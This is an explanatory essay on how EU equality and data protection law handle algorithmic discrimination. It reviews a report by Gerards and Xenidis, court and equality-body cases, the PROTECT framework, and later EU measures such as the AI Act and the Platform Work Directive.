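The case was pending when Gerards and Xenidis finished drafting. On 31 December 2020 a court in Bologna found indirect discrimination, because Deliveroo's system treated riders on strike the same as riders who did not turn up for other reasons. The court considered striking an expression of belief, a protected ground. Deliveroo had not shown how the algorithm worked in practice, which counted against the company.

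### Many concerns, few cases

The experts reported six kinds of problem. Biased data, discriminatory effects, secrecy and divided responsibility largely repeat the six challenges. One example is a Croatian app called "My employability", which tells job seekers how likely they are to find work within a year. Women who reported having a child under three got a lower estimate, while the app did not show men the question. The app does not decide who gets support, but the Croatian expert feared that it could discourage mothers from looking for work.

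Algorithmic discrimination was also hard to detect. A Polish bank used sensors and an algorithm to count how often its employees smiled at customers. Without permanent recordings of the sensor data, nobody could check afterwards whether the system counted some people's smiles less reliably than others'. In Germany, the federal and state ministers for equality said in 2020 that it seemed unrealistic to expect victims to detect and pursue algorithmic discrimination themselves.

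The last problem was the shortage of women in computing. Women made up 16% of Austria's IT students in 2016, for example, and 15.6% of Spain's information and communications professionals in 2017. Gerards and Xenidis cite scholars who argue that a lack of diversity among designers leads to biased systems. This is plausible, since a mixed team may notice faults that a team of men would miss. But the survey compares workforces, not the systems they built, so it cannot show how much difference hiring more women would make. The American hospital algorithm failed because its developers had it predict cost instead of illness, a mistake that a diverse team could also have made.

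Public debate was limited. About a third of the countries had some discussion specifically about algorithms and equality. In a slightly larger group, people mostly discussed privacy, ethics or transparency, and in the rest the subject had hardly come up. Many of the examples were American, such as COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. Gerards and Xenidis warn that these examples can mislead, because American discrimination law uses different concepts.

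None of the 31 countries had passed a law specifically against algorithmic discrimination, and most national courts had not seen a single case. One case that succeeded came from Finland. A man had tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender refused him without looking at his income. Its scoring system relied on statistics about people of his sex, age, first language and place of residence. Men scored lower than women, and Finnish speakers lower than Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

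In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice and threatened the lender with a fine of €100,000. The case was easier than most because the scoring openly used protected grounds and the lender disclosed how they affected it. Finnish law also covers age and language discrimination in consumer credit, while the EU directives would have protected him only against sex discrimination.

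### Why victims struggle to prove discrimination

EU equality law splits the burden of proof. The claimant first has to present facts from which a court can presume discrimination, known as a *prima facie case*. The defendant then has to prove that there was none.

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply to the supermarket chain, and its software selects 42 of the men (7%) and 8 of the women (2%) for interview. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in a thousand times, so these figures would make a strong prima facie case. But the chain has the full list of results, and a rejected woman knows only her own. Even if she tracked down 50 of the women and 50 of the men, she could expect to hear of one interview among the women and three or four among the men, which would prove very little.

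The Court of Justice dealt with this imbalance in *Meister* (2012). Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in her forties, applied for a job as a software developer at a German company. The company rejected her without an interview, advertised the job again and rejected her a second time. She suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of the person it had hired.

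The Court held that a rejected applicant has no right to find out whether the employer hired someone else. But a national court may treat a refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination among others. It could also consider that the company had not interviewed Meister even though it did not dispute her qualifications. The German Federal Labour Court still dismissed her claim in 2013.

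*Meister* therefore gives only modest help to people rejected by an algorithm. A company's silence can strengthen a case, but the claimant usually needs other evidence too.

The older *Danfoss* ruling (1989) may help more. A Danish employer paid individual wage supplements under a system that its employees could not understand, and women earned 6.85% less than men on average. The Court held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women in a relatively large group of employees earn less than men on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. The same reasoning would suit an opaque algorithm that sets pay, though the claimant would still need the average pay of women and men.

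A Dutch case shows how both steps can work with software. In 2020 Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, had to shine a lamp in her face before the university's exam software would detect it. In an interim decision in 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, found that she had established a presumption of discrimination. It based this finding on her own experience and on research showing that face detection often works less well on darker skin.

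The university then produced log data from its exams. In 2023 the Institute concluded from the data that the software had not put her at a disadvantage compared with other students, although it criticised how the university had handled her complaint. Pocornie had shifted the burden of proof without needing the code, and the university could meet that burden because the logs had been kept.

Cases are also harder to bring when responsibility is divided between a system's developers and its users. A rejected applicant can usually sue the employer, regardless of who wrote the software. Spain's data protection agency similarly holds that, under data protection law, organisations cannot excuse themselves by saying they did not understand a system they use. French organisations, by contrast, have suggested that developers and users should share liability.

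Suing the employer solves only part of the problem, however, because the employer may never have had the training data or the test results. The supplier has them, and may be in another country. The Irish expert added that multinationals with European headquarters in Ireland may recruit from their home country, outside the reach of Irish and EU law.

Gerards and Xenidis report a German proposal to adjust the burden of proof. The affected person would only have to present facts that suggest algorithmic discrimination. The software's provider would then have to prove, with program logs, evidence of proper supervision or other evidence, that the software had not caused it. This resembles the existing rule in the equality directives but would place the burden on the company that has the records.

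### Data protection law as a way in

In most countries, the GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, received much more attention than equality law. The GDPR has practical advantages for victims. It applies across nearly all sectors, and each member state has an authority that can investigate and impose fines. People can also ask what data an organisation holds on them without first showing that it did anything wrong.

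Discrimination sometimes breaches the GDPR too. The Dutch tax authority used nationality to assess the risk of childcare benefit fraud, and in July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority declared this unlawful and discriminatory.

Still, the GDPR leaves out much of what equality law covers. It gives a rejected woman access to her own data, but not to the men's results, which she needs for comparison. Its list of sensitive data, which organisations may use only under strict conditions, includes ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. An insurer therefore needs no special permission under that list to feed sex or age into a model. For the listed grounds, the restrictions also make it harder for an honest company to collect the data it needs to test for discrimination.

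Another limit is that the GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might escape it by having an employee approve each score. In *SCHUFA* (2023) the Court of Justice made this harder by holding that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

Gerards and Xenidis list 15 countries where public debate had not covered how data protection law and equality law interact. They call this a majority, though 15 is just under half of the 31.

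A later Austrian case shows how far the right of access can reach. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment. The company invoked trade secrets, and years of litigation followed.

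On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that a company could explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see (Mondaq, *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*).

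CK did not claim discrimination, but the ruling could help people who do. If a lender used sex directly, an honest explanation might reveal that a man would have got the loan. It would reveal much less about a model that infers sex from many weak clues, because changing any one of them would barely affect the score. The right to an explanation also covers only a person's own case, so CK could learn why the company had assessed her as it did, but not whether it had treated women worse than men.

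### Can algorithms make discrimination easier to prove?

Kleinberg and colleagues are more optimistic. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), they argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect, because human decisions are opaque too. A recruiter can always give a respectable reason for rejecting a woman, and may believe it.

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish between the *trainer*, the process that builds a model, and the *screener*, the finished model that scores people. An investigator can examine the choices behind the trainer, such as what the developers tried to predict and which data they used. She can also run applications through the screener, change a detail and run them again. She can do both without understanding the formula. The study of the American hospital algorithm supports their argument, because Obermeyer and colleagues found the mistake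 by comparing the algorithm's scores with the patients' health.

Kleinberg and colleagues expect these benefits only if developers keep the training data and a record of their choices, and investigators can get access to both. Access is harder to get in much of Europe than in the United States, where claimants can usually demand far more documents from the other side before trial. Changing one detail at a time is a weak test for a model that relies on proxies, so investigators have to compare results for real groups of men and women.

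The French benefits case shows how difficult access can be. La Quadrature du Net reports that CNAF published the source code of its current algorithm on 15 January 2026, more than a year after the case began. Five days later, the agency was still arguing in court that source code should stay secret. Before they had the code, the claimants obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 which, they say, recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects. If they are right, the agency's own measurement of results was the most useful evidence.

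Outsiders can sometimes measure an algorithm's results. The campaign group Global Witness placed job advertisements on Facebook without targeting either sex, then used Facebook's figures to see who had been shown them. Ali and colleagues had used essentially the same method in the United States. Global Witness and a Dutch foundation then took the question of indirect discrimination to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

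On 18 February 2025 the Institute decided that Facebook's owner, Meta, had discriminated on grounds of sex. It found that Facebook showed advertisements for "typically female professions" mainly to women, according to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The Institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm.

Global Witness and two French women's organisations brought a similar complaint to the Défenseur des droits, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. On 10 October 2025 the Défenseur also found indirect sex discrimination and gave Meta three months to report what it would change. Meta rejected the decision, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Neither decision is binding like a court judgment,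 but both show that complainants can persuade an equality body without seeing any code.

The method worked because anyone can buy advertisements on Facebook, which tells advertisers the sex, but not the ethnic origin, of the people their advertisements reach. A job seeker could not have gathered this evidence just by using Facebook, because she would not have seen the advertisements it withheld from her.

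Sometimes even the company lacks the data. The Dutch dating app Breeze suspected that its matching algorithm disadvantaged users with darker skin, and in 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights agreed that the suspicion was justified, according to *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025). But Breeze did not record its users' ethnic origin or skin colour, so it could not simply compare how often the algorithm recommended members of each group.

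## What did the authors recommend, and what has been done?

Gerards and Xenidis combine changes to the law with training and technical measures, because better rules on proof would not help a company like Breeze, which lacked the data to test its own algorithm. They think equality law should be neutral about technology, so they would rather amend the existing directives and have courts interpret them more broadly than create a special statute on algorithmic discrimination.

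Gerards and Xenidis do not want to ban algorithms, which can also help to find discrimination. In a Dutch pilot project, an algorithm searched about two million job advertisements for age discrimination and found more than 40,000 suspect passages, though it could find only what employers had put in writing. Belgian labour inspectors who receive a complaint may search databases for signs of discrimination, and a prosecutor can then authorise test calls to the employer. However, one inspector said that the data lacked some categories, such as maternity.

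### Changes to the law

The Horizontal Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2008, would extend protection on religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation beyond employment. Gerards and Xenidis want the EU to adopt it because it would cover consumer profiling. The gay customer whose travel insurer raises his premium would then have a claim. The directive would not change the law on sex discrimination, so they also want the EU to remove that law's exceptions for media, advertising and education. Otherwise, software that assigns pupils to schools could disadvantage girls without breaching EU law.

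Gerards and Xenidis want a clear ban on intersectional discrimination because *Parris* left people without a remedy when the harm comes only from a combination of grounds. Two of the directives mention "multiple discrimination", but only in their recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law and create no rights by themselves.

More boldly, they ask the Court of Justice to use the open list in Article 21 of the Charter to recognise new grounds similar to the listed ones, so that a proxy or a combination of grounds could count. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court, does this. In *Kiyutin v. Russia* (2011), it protected a man with HIV because the European Convention on Human Rights bans discrimination on any "other status". Article 21 could also apply in areas that the equality directives don't cover, when a member state is applying EU law. In *Léger* (2015), for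 example, the Court of Justice used it to examine a French rule that excluded men who have sex with men from giving blood.

The Court has good reason to be cautious about adding new grounds. The EU treaties list the six grounds on which the EU may legislate against discrimination, and every member state's government must agree to such legislation. If the Court added a seventh ground to the directives, it would bypass that procedure.

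Gerards and Xenidis also want public bodies to take over much of the enforcement, because a single victim can rarely afford a case or see the wider pattern of discrimination. Equality bodies would get powers to investigate, audit and punish, to issue binding decisions and to go to court. Trade unions and campaign groups could bring collective claims. The report is inconsistent about who would handle enforcement at EU level. In the summary, they suggest "an EU equality body", but in the detailed chapter they give the powers to national bodies and want the existing European Institute for Gender Equality only to collect and publish data.

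Finally, they propose an EU accreditation scheme for agencies that would test and license algorithms in fields where discrimination is illegal. Certification could stop a bad product before it harms anyone, but it can cover only the product, not how a buyer uses it. If the supermarket chain bought a certified hiring model, applied it to a very different group of applicants and interviewed only the top 50, the process could still discriminate.

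### "Instruction to discriminate"

The most original proposal uses the directives' existing ban on *instructions to discriminate*. For example, if an estate agency orders its staff not to let flats to Roma tenants, the law treats the order itself as discrimination.

Now suppose that the agency gives no such order but buys software that scores applicants, and the software advises staff to reject Roma applicants far more often than others. Gerards and Xenidis argue as follows:

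1. The software's advice is an instruction about which decision to make.
2. Staff are free to ignore it, but the ban covers incitement as well as orders, and automation bias makes them likely to comply.
3. If the advice is discriminatory, it therefore counts as an instruction to discriminate.
4. The agency is responsible, because it chose to have its staff work with the software. The developer may be responsible too.

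They expect this to change behaviour before any case reaches court. Developers would test their products or have them certified, buyers would ask for the certificates, and contracts would settle who pays if something goes wrong.

The argument does little to avoid the difficult choice between direct and indirect discrimination, which is what Gerards and Xenidis most hope it will do. Step 3 brings that choice back, because someone still has to decide whether the advice is discriminatory, and they note that some of the directives refer to an instruction to "direct or indirect discrimination". If the software relies on postcodes, the agency will say that using them is objectively justified and that there was therefore no discrimination to instruct. The argument also gives the agency no new responsibility, because it was already liable without proof of intent. Nor does the argument cover software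 that rejects applicants automatically, since no one receives an instruction.

The proposal is more useful against the developer, who never dealt with the tenant and may not be liable under an ordinary claim. It might also allow a claim as soon as the software makes a recommendation, even if an employee overrules it. Both uses depend on a court accepting that a developer can "instruct" a customer's staff without ever having met them. The Court of Justice had not interpreted the concept of instruction when Gerards and Xenidis wrote.

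### PROTECT: a city buys a fraud detection system

Gerards and Xenidis combine their recommendations in a seven-part framework called PROTECT. The table below applies it to a hypothetical city that wants software to choose which of its 10,000 households on benefits the city should investigate for fraud. The framework seldom specifies who must do what, so the right-hand column is one reasonable reading.

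| Part | What it could require |
|---|---|
| Prevent | The supplier puts a diverse and well-trained team on the design. The city assesses the effects on equality before it signs, and may decide not to buy. |
| Redress | The contract settles who answers for discrimination. Households can go to an equality body or a court. |
| Open | The supplier lets outside monitors see the source code and data. |
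| Train | The supplier's engineers, the city's caseworkers and local judges learn how such software can discriminate. |
| Explain | The city tells households that software selected them, and why. |
| Control | A caseworker decides whether to investigate, and a supervisor reviews those decisions. |
| Test | An auditor tests the software before the city uses it, and the city keeps comparing the results for different groups. |

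The "Open" recommendation, which calls for transparency, is likely to meet resistance. Gerards and Xenidis mention BOSCO, software the Spanish government used to decide on electricity subsidies, which led to over half a million rejections. The organisation Civio went to court because the government would not release the source code. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in Civio's favour in 2025, years after the first request. A city could also object that publishing its fraud criteria would help people evade them.

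"Test" does not specify what to measure. Suppose the city investigates 500 households, with these results, and that there is no other fraud:

| | Ethnic minority | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Households on benefits | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Households investigated | 250 | 250 |
| Cases of fraud | 50 | 50 |
| Honest households investigated | 200 of 1,950 (10.3%) | 200 of 7,950 (2.5%) |

The supplier can correctly say that the software is equally accurate for both groups, because one in five of the households it flags in each group has committed fraud. An honest minority household can correctly reply that it is four times as likely to be investigated as an honest majority household. Because the fraud rates differ, the city could make both measures equal only if the software caught a much smaller share of the fraud in the minority group. Gerards and Xenidis summarise advice from the French think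 tank Institut Montaigne, which would compare the error rates in the bottom row. PROTECT does not specify a measure, so a supplier could pick the one that makes its product look best.

The city also needs to know which households belong to the minority before it can fill in the table. Gerards and Xenidis accept that developers may need sensitive data to remove bias, but PROTECT has no rule for when they may use such data. This is a serious omission because the GDPR restricts the use of data such as ethnic origin.

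"Control" has a different weakness, which is that people defer to computers, as Gerards and Xenidis themselves warn. They cite criticism of Spanish police for rubber-stamping the output of VioGén, which predicts violence against women. People can also add to the bias. *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) describes a Dutch agency that used risk scores to look for student grant fraud. Students with a non-European migration background got higher scores, and staff also selected them by hand for home visits more often.

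Gerards and Xenidis recommend training and more than one reviewer. In a footnote, they also mention Olsen and colleagues' "administrative Turing test", in which officials check decisions without knowing whether a person or a machine made them. The city could do something similar by mixing randomly chosen households with those the software picked. Caseworkers would then have less reason to assume guilt, and the random cases would show how much fraud there is in each group.

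### What the EU has done since 2021

Several later laws resemble these recommendations, but the report did not necessarily cause them. The Commission proposed the Pay Transparency Directive, for example, six days before the report came out.

| Recommendation | What followed | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the Horizontal Directive | The Commission planned to withdraw it, then changed its mind | Under negotiation in November 2025 |
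| Close the gaps on media, advertising and education | No general reform | Exceptions remain |
| Ban intersectional discrimination | Pay Transparency Directive, for pay only | National laws due by 7 June 2026 |
| Strengthen equality bodies | Two directives in 2024 | National laws due by 19 June 2026 |
| Human control and monitoring | Platform Work Directive | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
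| Impact assessment, testing and human control | AI Act | Most high-risk uses from 2 December 2027 |
| Allow sensitive data for bias testing | Amendment to the AI Act | In force since 27 July 2026 |

The proposal for a Horizontal Directive dates from 2 July 2008. It has still not been adopted because the Council, where the member states' governments vote, must approve it unanimously and with Parliament's consent, according to SIEPS (2025), a Swedish research institute. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, according to EPR's *Equal Treatment Directive Negotiations to Restart after Cancelled Withdrawal*. By 10 March, 23 of the 27 governments had reaffirmed their support for the text, Agence Europe's *Withdrawal of 'anti-discrimination' directive* (2025) reports.

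The European Commission gave way in July. In a letter to ministers, it cited the support of Parliament and a large majority of member states, and said the proposal was now among its priorities for 2026. That keeps the proposal under consideration but adds no votes for it. The most recent opponents were Germany, Italy and Czechia, according to the European Disability Forum's *Good news on Equal Treatment Directive*. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment* (2025), a progress report of 11 November, still described what the directive "would" do.

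The Pay Transparency Directive expressly recognises intersectional discrimination, which it defines as a combination of sex with one or more other protected grounds. A minority woman who earns less than both minority men and majority women can therefore rely on it. A workplace pension counts as pay, but David Parris could not rely on the directive because neither of the grounds in his case was sex. Employers also have no duty to collect data on grounds other than sex, so the combination may be hard to prove. The directive does more for ordinary sex discrimination claims, because workers can ask for the average pay of women and men who do the same work or work of equal value. The claimants in *Danfoss* needed this kind of figure.

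The two directives of 2024 require equality bodies to have independence, adequate resources and a role in court proceedings. Each country can choose whether its equality body issues binding decisions or only opinions, so the binding powers that Gerards and Xenidis wanted remain optional. The passage about giving these bodies the means to assess automated systems is in the recitals. Neither directive creates an EU equality body.

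The duties in the Platform Work Directive, which covers companies such as Deliveroo, are far more specific than anything in PROTECT. The directive forbids platforms to use automated systems to infer a worker's ethnic origin or disability, or to predict whether workers will exercise rights such as collective action. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment. If they find a high risk of discrimination, they must change the system or stop using it. Only a human may decide to close a worker's account.

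### The AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that employers, lenders and benefit offices use. Developers must examine their data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to reduce it. They must also design the system so that a person can oversee it, overrule it and stay aware of automation bias. Being aware of a bias does not prevent it, so the Act has the same weakness as the "Control" recommendation.

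The city would also have to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before using a high-risk system. The city would describe which groups the system may harm, how staff will supervise it and how people can complain, and send the result to the authority that supervises the market. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers, so the supermarket chain could use its hiring model without an assessment. The duty is therefore much narrower than the equality impact assessments that Gerards and Xenidis proposed.

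Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by safety laws, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act does not yet require a city that buys a fraud system today to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights first, though equality law and the GDPR already apply.

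The same amendment made testing easier. The original Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. The new Article 4a keeps that rule and, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, extends the permission to organisations that use such systems and to systems that are not high-risk. In these added cases, the purpose must be to prevent unlawful discrimination or risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The city could therefore have a legal basis for the ethnic comparison in the table above, but if it has never recorded ethnic origin, it would still have to ask people for it or estimate it.

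Certification has taken a different form from the one in the report. For most high-risk uses, the AI Act lets developers assess their own products. Authorities will presume that developers who follow official technical standards comply with the Act. Xenidis points out that this presumption does not extend to equality law, so a product can meet the standards and still discriminate unlawfully.

### The gaps that remain

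Xenidis wrote the 2025 report for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, in cooperation with equality bodies in Belgium, Finland and Portugal. The national sections draw on interviews with experts from the three countries, held in late 2024 and early 2025.

The gaps in the equality directives have not changed since 2021. Xenidis adds that it is still hard to find out which systems public authorities use. The AI Act sets up a public register, but only authorities will be able to see the entries on policing, migration and border control. Simple rule-based programs can discriminate too, but the Act may not cover them because they do not meet its definition of AI. Deliveroo's points system may have been such a program.

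In 2025 the Commission also withdrew a directive on AI liability that it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and to presume a breach of duty if they refused. Its withdrawal may matter more to a rejected applicant than the delay to the AI Act, because such cases usually fail for lack of evidence.

Xenidis also fears that companies will misuse the AI Act's exemption for systems in high-risk areas that perform only a narrow or preparatory task. This worry seems less serious, because the exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Most software that scores job applicants or benefit claimants therefore cannot qualify.

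### Rules for each sector instead?

Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a Dutch legal scholar who has also written with Gerards, proposed a different approach in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2020). He agrees that equality law and data protection law both help but have serious weaknesses. He would have lawmakers write new rules sector by sector, because the same technique raises different problems in each. Insurers, for example, exist partly to distinguish between risks, while the police are supposed to presume innocence. He thinks lawmakers should ask what the existing rules in a sector are for, how algorithms threaten that purpose and whether the rules need to change.

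The Platform Work Directive shows the strength of this approach. It specifies which data platforms may not use, which decisions people must make and how often companies must check for problems. It also applies to simple automated systems that the AI Act may not cover. Governments could adopt it by qualified majority, whereas the Horizontal Directive needs unanimity and a handful of governments have blocked it for years. One of the two directives on equality bodies also needed unanimity, but governments still adopted it.

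General equality law works better than sector rules when a problem arises that lawmakers did not foresee. Few governments would have thought to write rules on bias in dating apps, but the Dutch equality body could deal with Breeze under existing law. A general ban on discrimination also applies to a scoring model whether banks, landlords or phone companies use it, without a new statute for each sector. Gerards and Xenidis are right to want that ban to cover all six grounds in all these markets. Sector rules could then settle what their framework leaves open, such as which error rates a benefits office must compare and how long it must keep the records.
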